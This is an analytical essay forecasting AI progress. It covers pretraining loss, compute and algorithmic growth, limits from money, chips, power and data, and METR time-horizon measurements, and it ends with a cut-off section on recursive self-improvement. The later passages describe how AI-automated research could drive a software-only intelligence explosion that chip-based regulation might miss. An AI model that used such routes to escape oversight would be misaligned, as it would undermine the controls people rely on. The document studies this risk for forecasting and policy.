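The losses of OpenAI's models since 2022 are the best public evidence of how pretraining has progressed at a leading company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

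Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports this conclusion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
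|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, presumably in large part because it was better pretrained. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the loss.

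In 2026 pretraining began to improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of OpenAI's models for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate. A scaling law would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more compute than the one before.

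OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was releasing a backlog. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained larger models in quick succession on chips it already had.

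If that is right, the steep part of the curve is a poor guide to the future. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the recent rate, or in a year or more at the long-run average. The data since February cover less than a year, which is too short to show which rate will continue.

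Some of the acceleration might also come from the measurements. Zvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects this, though Zvi doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make the older losses hard to compare with the newer ones, but that change came too early to explain a break in February 2026. Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same sample, with the same tokens, and measured a loss of 0.819, which is well below GPT-4's and close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

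Even an accurate record of losses doesn't separate the effects of compute and algorithms, because either can lower the loss. Separating them also requires knowing how much compute each model used, and Kaplan gave some information about this for Anthropic. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high.

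Transformer cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. That comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. A Claude model that used just under 10^26 operations would have had less than five times GPT-4's training compute, despite coming out about three years later. The largest training runs had previously grown about fourfold a year, which would have meant a 64-fold increase over three years.

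*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, reports that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not simply move the work from pretraining to post-training. But Kaplan said "most" models, and a reply to the post notes that the largest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations.

If outsiders have been overestimating training compute, they have probably been underestimating algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers believe that a company's training compute grew 50-fold in three years when it grew only fivefold. The models' abilities are the same either way, so the gain from algorithms over those years must have been ten times as large as the researchers thought. An estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year would then rise to about 6.5-fold.

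Kaplan's finding is consistent with compute still being important, because the training total for a finished model leaves out the experiments needed to develop its methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's chips could perhaps train a model of the same quality if someone gave it the methods and data, but developing them itself would have been much harder.

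### Forecasts based on compute alone

A forecaster who counts only chips and spending will probably predict dates that are too late. Suppose some level of ability requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models used. The table shows how long developers would take to reach it at the growth rates above.

| Algorithms | Spending grows 2.5-fold a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
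| No improvement | 7.0 years | 22.7 years |
| 3 times a year | 3.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 6 times a year | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |

Few forecasters ignore algorithmic progress completely, but some have assumed it would be slow. In an influential 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. That is only a 1.3- to 1.4-fold improvement a year, far below the threefold or sixfold that researchers have measured since.

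Forecasters who tracked only the size of pretraining runs could also have concluded in 2025 that progress had stalled, when models were in fact getting much better at mathematics and programming. By the trend of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 should have used about 10^27 operations in pretraining, according to Transformer, but it used less than GPT-4.5 had. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found ways to improve models with less compute than enlarging them would take.

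The same problem affects governments that want to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Some proposals for international agreements assume that only large, easily monitored computing centres could train dangerous AI. backslashN worries that this assumption is no longer safe if a leading model takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because much smaller centres might soon be enough.

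Physical compute is still the easiest input to count, and it sets a rough limit on how many experiments and copies of a model a company can run. For a forecast, a company's total stock of chips is probably a better measure than the size of its largest training run.

The "spending stays flat" column is probably too optimistic because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if companies stopped buying more chips. Many past gains appeared only in larger models, and researchers used a growing supply of compute to find them. Nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress would slow without that growth, since the compute available to AI companies has grown throughout the period these studies cover.

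## Can compute and data keep growing?

AI companies have found better algorithms while buying more chips every year, so if chip purchases grow more slowly, algorithmic progress could slow too. A shortage of money, chips, electric power or training text could limit growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, published in 2024, estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. It left open whether companies would be willing to pay for such runs.

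| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electric power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. That would be enough for runs to keep growing fourfold a year. They expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second.

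The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Fourfold growth a year would bring that to 2 × 10^29 in a little over four years, so the trend was still on schedule. But the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so the total supply of chips matters more than the size of the largest run.

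### Money

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was rising about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was rising 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash in about the third quarter of 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more than they took in that quarter. Epoch AI's trend lines had Google reaching that point only in early 2027, and Meta only in the third quarter of 2027.

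Investors reacted badly. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's owner, lost about $500 billion of its market value in its worst trading day ever, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slower growth in search advertising was part of the reason. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

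Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) argues that lenders will supply enough money for now. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the programme. In the largest deal, they committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this debt. Some investors will lend on Anthropic's promise alone, but they charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

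Google gives similar guarantees for the data centres. But Google and Broadcom profit from the same boom, so a slump that left Anthropic unable to pay would probably weaken its guarantors too.

Financial analysts don't expect the big cloud companies' capital spending to keep growing at its present rate. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

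OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing their compute quickly for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their combined share at 15–20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, that share doubles in about two and a half years. If it reaches 40% by mid-2028 and the world's compute then only doubles each year, the two companies could quadruple theirs just once more, which would bring their share to 80%.

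After that, Epoch AI calculates, fourfold growth would require total capital spending to more than double every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. That seems possible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth greatly. A lack of money is therefore likely to slow the growth of the leading companies' compute in about 2028 or 2029. Their compute would still grow after that, because even flat spending adds new chips every year and the chips keep improving.

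### Chips

Chip supply is already a constraint. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

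An AI chip needs advanced logic to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck until early 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expanded its packaging capacity roughly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Memory has since become the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. All three major memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

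The research firm Omdia also expects shortages to last until at least 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, thinks packaging is still in very short supply and expects the shortage to ease only slightly by 2027.

Advanced logic may be the next limit on AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. Even if they took all of it, their supply would grow only about eightfold, and further growth would need new factories.

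### Electric power

By mid-2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses at its peak. Ostrovsky finds that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled each year. If that continues, US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 120 gigawatts all US industry averaged in 2025. The 2024 study had allowed for only about 30 gigawatts.

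Ostrovsky thinks the power supply will probably keep up, because electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs. A company willing to buy the chips can usually afford its own gas turbines. xAI used this approach to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Data centres could also switch off part of their load when other customers need the most power. If they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at those times, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. But this is technically difficult, and few data centres do it yet.

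The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year counting from 2025. AI chips have historically done about 28% more work per unit of energy each year. At that rate, computing power would grow only about 1.6-fold a year. The agency's figure covers electricity used worldwide, while Ostrovsky's covers the capacity US data centres would need, but this difference can't explain such a large gap. If the agency is right, compute growth will slow sharply well before 2030.

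The agency also reports shortages of turbines and transformers and long waits for grid connections. Power supply is therefore already delaying some projects, even if it doesn't limit the whole industry before 2030. Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts Meta's much larger Hyperion site at four to five years. Companies planning sites that large must commit money long before they know whether the previous generation of models has paid off.

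### Training text

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available.

The Chinchilla model from the previous section learned from 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 800 trillion tokens, which is roughly the whole indexed web, including spam. The text required doubles whenever compute quadruples, so on the old trend developers would have run short of text around 2030.

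Developers are using text much more slowly than that. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, this implies less than 20 trillion tokens, or about 3% of the web. Some developers train on more tokens per parameter than this, and good text may be only a small part of the web. But KSL, a Utah news site, reports that when METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, it found no shortage of data or computing power holding back the company's progress. Since developers can also train on model-generated data, text is unlikely to be the main limit before 2030.

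### How a slowdown in compute would change the dates

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find.

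From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and the compute used for research and training both grew at steady rates. In the model, this can happen only if each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor. It follows that

growth in time horizon = c × growth in compute

where c is a constant that the researchers estimated from OpenAI's past. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double, or 14 months instead of the seven that were typical in those years.

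As a check, the researchers compared language models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family differ in size but were built with the same methods, so differences between them come mainly from compute. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model implies, but levelled off a little among the largest language models. They consider this evidence supportive but not decisive.

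They then used OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in the press, in which spending stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 at the old rate, but not until 2033 with OpenAI's planned spending. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because less of the progress happens before the slowdown begins.

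Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. The trend has since been faster, with the horizon doubling about every four months in METR's newer measurements. At that pace, the horizon would reach one month around the end of 2027, before OpenAI planned to slow down, so most of the four-year delay would disappear.

The model also assumes that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves AI without more chips. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that assumption. METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic was progressing faster, and thought the most likely cause was help from AI.

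### Why the late 2020s matter so much

If spending stops growing, effective compute will grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 from better hardware × 3 from better algorithms) instead of about 11-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the yearly improvement in algorithms would also fall, from threefold to about 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year.

A forecaster who has no idea how much more effective compute AGI needs might give a 10% chance to AGI arriving during each of the next ten tenfold increases. The faster effective compute grows, the more of this range it covers each year.

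| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of AGI added each year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.5-fold | 11.25 times | 10.5 points |
| Spending grows 1.8-fold, about the cloud companies' current rate | 8.1 times | 9 points |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms improve as before | 4.5 times | 6.5 points |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms slow too | 2.1 times | 3 points |

This forecaster would put the chance of AGI at about 50% after five years at the fastest rate, but the next five years, with flat spending and slower algorithmic progress, would add only about 16 points. Many forecasts therefore give the late 2020s an unusually large share of the probability. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time spending levels off, the wait could be long. The real slowdown would be more gradual than in the table, and it might not happen at all if AI can do enough of the research.

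### Slowing down on purpose

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported another idea in the essay, giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside AI companies. That would let outsiders see how fast a company was moving but wouldn't slow it down. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

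In his response to METR's November report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described outside evaluators as part of the company's "commitment to pacing the frontier". METR's data ended in late October, only about six weeks after the essay, so they can't show whether Anthropic has since changed course. The company was also preparing to go public, which gives it a reason to keep its models ahead of its rivals'.

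Most of the forecasts described so far don't allow for a deliberate slowdown. The 2024 study covered only what was technically feasible, and the dates for high-level machine intelligence in the researcher surveys are conditional on no major disruption to science. Extending a trend line also means assuming that companies will keep trying as hard as before. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons growth would depart from its trend.

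A forecaster can account for a possible slowdown by estimating the chance of AGI with and without one, then weighting each estimate by how likely that case is. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows down and 20% if the leading companies do, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. The 20% estimate should depend on what the companies agree to limit. For instance, a cap on the size of training runs would still let them improve their algorithms and data.

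## What do trends in measured ability show?

Chips, algorithms and data matter to forecasters because of what developers can build with them, which tests of finished models measure directly. Of these test records, forecasters most often use METR's chart of time horizons, which measure task length by how long skilled humans take to do the work.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't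 distort much. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at 80% reliability:

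80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours when β is 1 and about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the second case, with a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt and failed another third every time. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest, so letting it try again often wouldn't have helped.

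METR's long tasks, such as repairing a complex program in which each fix reveals a new problem, are hard to split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

### The trend since 2019

When METR published its method in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR found that steady doubling fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

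*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results, which come from a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
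| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the variation comes from the tasks rather than the models. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its test and removed 15. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 then fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper.

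Even so, growth has clearly been faster than the original seven-month trend. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the seven-month pace would return in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and couldn't keep doing so once that training used a large share of their compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

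### Extrapolating to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 requires 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months at the new rate (autumn 2028) or about 43 months at the old rate (mid-2030).

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 13.5 hours, if METR's figure is twice too high | 7.2 | 26 months | 50 months |
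| 2.7 hours, if the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% one | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

An error in the growth rate affects the forecast date much more than an error in the starting point. If today's horizon is half what METR reports, the date moves back by one doubling time, which is less than four months at the new rate.

An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could, about half the time, finish a self-contained software project that would take a skilled newcomer a year. It could not necessarily replace an employee for a year. METR's human testers have never seen the project, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee would be faster, and much of their job would involve dealing with colleagues and deciding what is worth doing.

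Such a forecast would also be hard to check. Timing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours, or a century of full-time work. METR has only just extended its tests to tasks longer than a day, and the trend might change at any task length between that and a year.

### Combining many benchmarks

Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, builds on the single-scale method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets an ability and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and together these should reproduce the scores:

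score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

Points on the index have no natural meaning, but Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that a rise of about five points has coincided with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

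*METR Time Horizons* reports that the index has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. METR's doubling time also roughly halved, and this agreement makes it less likely that the speed-up is a quirk of METR's tasks. But it doesn't show that AI has improved faster at everything. Epoch AI warns that the measures on which it finds acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings that Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

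Any claim about the speed of AI progress, including the claim that it is accelerating, also needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). No measure of AI ability has this property.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 in late 2023 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Horizons passed through the easier range between those dates, so their rapid growth in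 that period probably overstated the improvement in ability. This can't explain the later growth from one hour to 27 hours.

### How large are the errors?

METR's estimates for individual models are rough. Its January 2026 update put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over 12 hours. METR had only 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it needed harder tasks, which it introduced in November.

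In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depended on its choices, and considered the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected the model was simply good at the few public ones that involve optimising code.

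The fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. A model that sometimes fails very easy tasks gets a flatter curve, which implies more success on very long tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

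Estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, and correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%. But METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting those failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

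In the same reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Reliability and tidy tasks

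The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because the main weakness of current AI is that people can't depend on it. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. Reliability matters more in work like surgery than in programming, where people can often test an attempt and discard it if it fails.

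METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: computers score the tasks automatically, they involve no cooperation or competition with others, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace human workers. That goes too far, since a model that couldn't do tidy tasks would surely fail at messy ones, though workers also need abilities that tidy tasks don't test.

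METR agrees with much of this criticism. It reports that AI does worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth in horizons but very different levels. In January 2026 METR noted that horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

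SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark made from real problems in shared software projects, and an AI passes if its code satisfies the project's tests. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote. The agents might have done better if they had received comments and tried again, as human programmers normally do.

A stricter standard like this can shorten a time horizon by much more than half. Suppose half of the work that passes a test is unusable, however long the task. A model would then produce usable work half the time only on tasks where it always passes the test.

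METR's November tests included work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

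AI and people can also be compared by cost on open-ended work. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, with AI achieving more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, which volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.5%. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the models were better value than people only for small improvements.

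### Time horizons inside AI companies

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that data from AI companies contradict the famous charts. He calculated that AI could complete research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and he argued that the gap was growing. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

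OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure matches Naam's, but it is uncertain because it is much shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

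Naam is right that the horizon for real research is much shorter, but how much shorter depends on the reliability chosen. METR's horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's at 50% reliability (27 hours compared with 2.2) and 33 times at 80%.

The growth rate also depends on the success rate required. The same method gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March, which implies a doubling roughly every five months. METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so at those rates the gap between the two 50% horizons would nearly double each year. At 80%, the horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam's claim that reliable performance is improving slowly. But agents improved substantially at long tasks, completing a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Google's data cover only one period and can't show a trend.

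Part of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations measure human time. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect how long its own researchers would need. Naam acknowledges that experts in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If so, METR's 27-hour tasks would take an OpenAI researcher about 2.7 hours, and the gap at 50% would almost disappear, though a threefold gap would remain at 80%.

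The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they hand over harder work as the agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement.

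OpenAI's data are a better starting point than METR's for forecasting when AI could do a researcher's job, because they come from the job itself. If the 50% horizon starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 49 months, or late 2030, roughly two years later than METR's current trend implies. That estimate is based on two months of data from one company. The target is also harder, since it is a year of work for someone who already knows the project. AI could speed up research long before then by doing the shorter tasks that make up most projects.

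## Could AI research done by AI speed itself up?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't certain. In its economic models, progress may not keep accelerating even if AI takes over AI research completely, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

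*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process in which AI agents, people, automated tests and computers produce improvements together, and each round adds to their capacity to produce the next. This is broader than one program rewriting its own code, which is an easy way to picture Good's argument. More AI involvement in research doesn't show that such a process has begun, because an AI that makes one part of training cheaper may be no better at research afterwards.

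Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI could do all the work of AI researchers, better software alone might produce an intelligence explosion, even if the number of chips stayed the same. It could be much faster than one that had to wait for new chip factories, and regulations that track chips could miss it.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would rise to many millions within a few years. By comparison, 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 10,000 people do research on the most advanced AI. But the first AI able to do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts,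 until better software reduced the computing each copy needed.

### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

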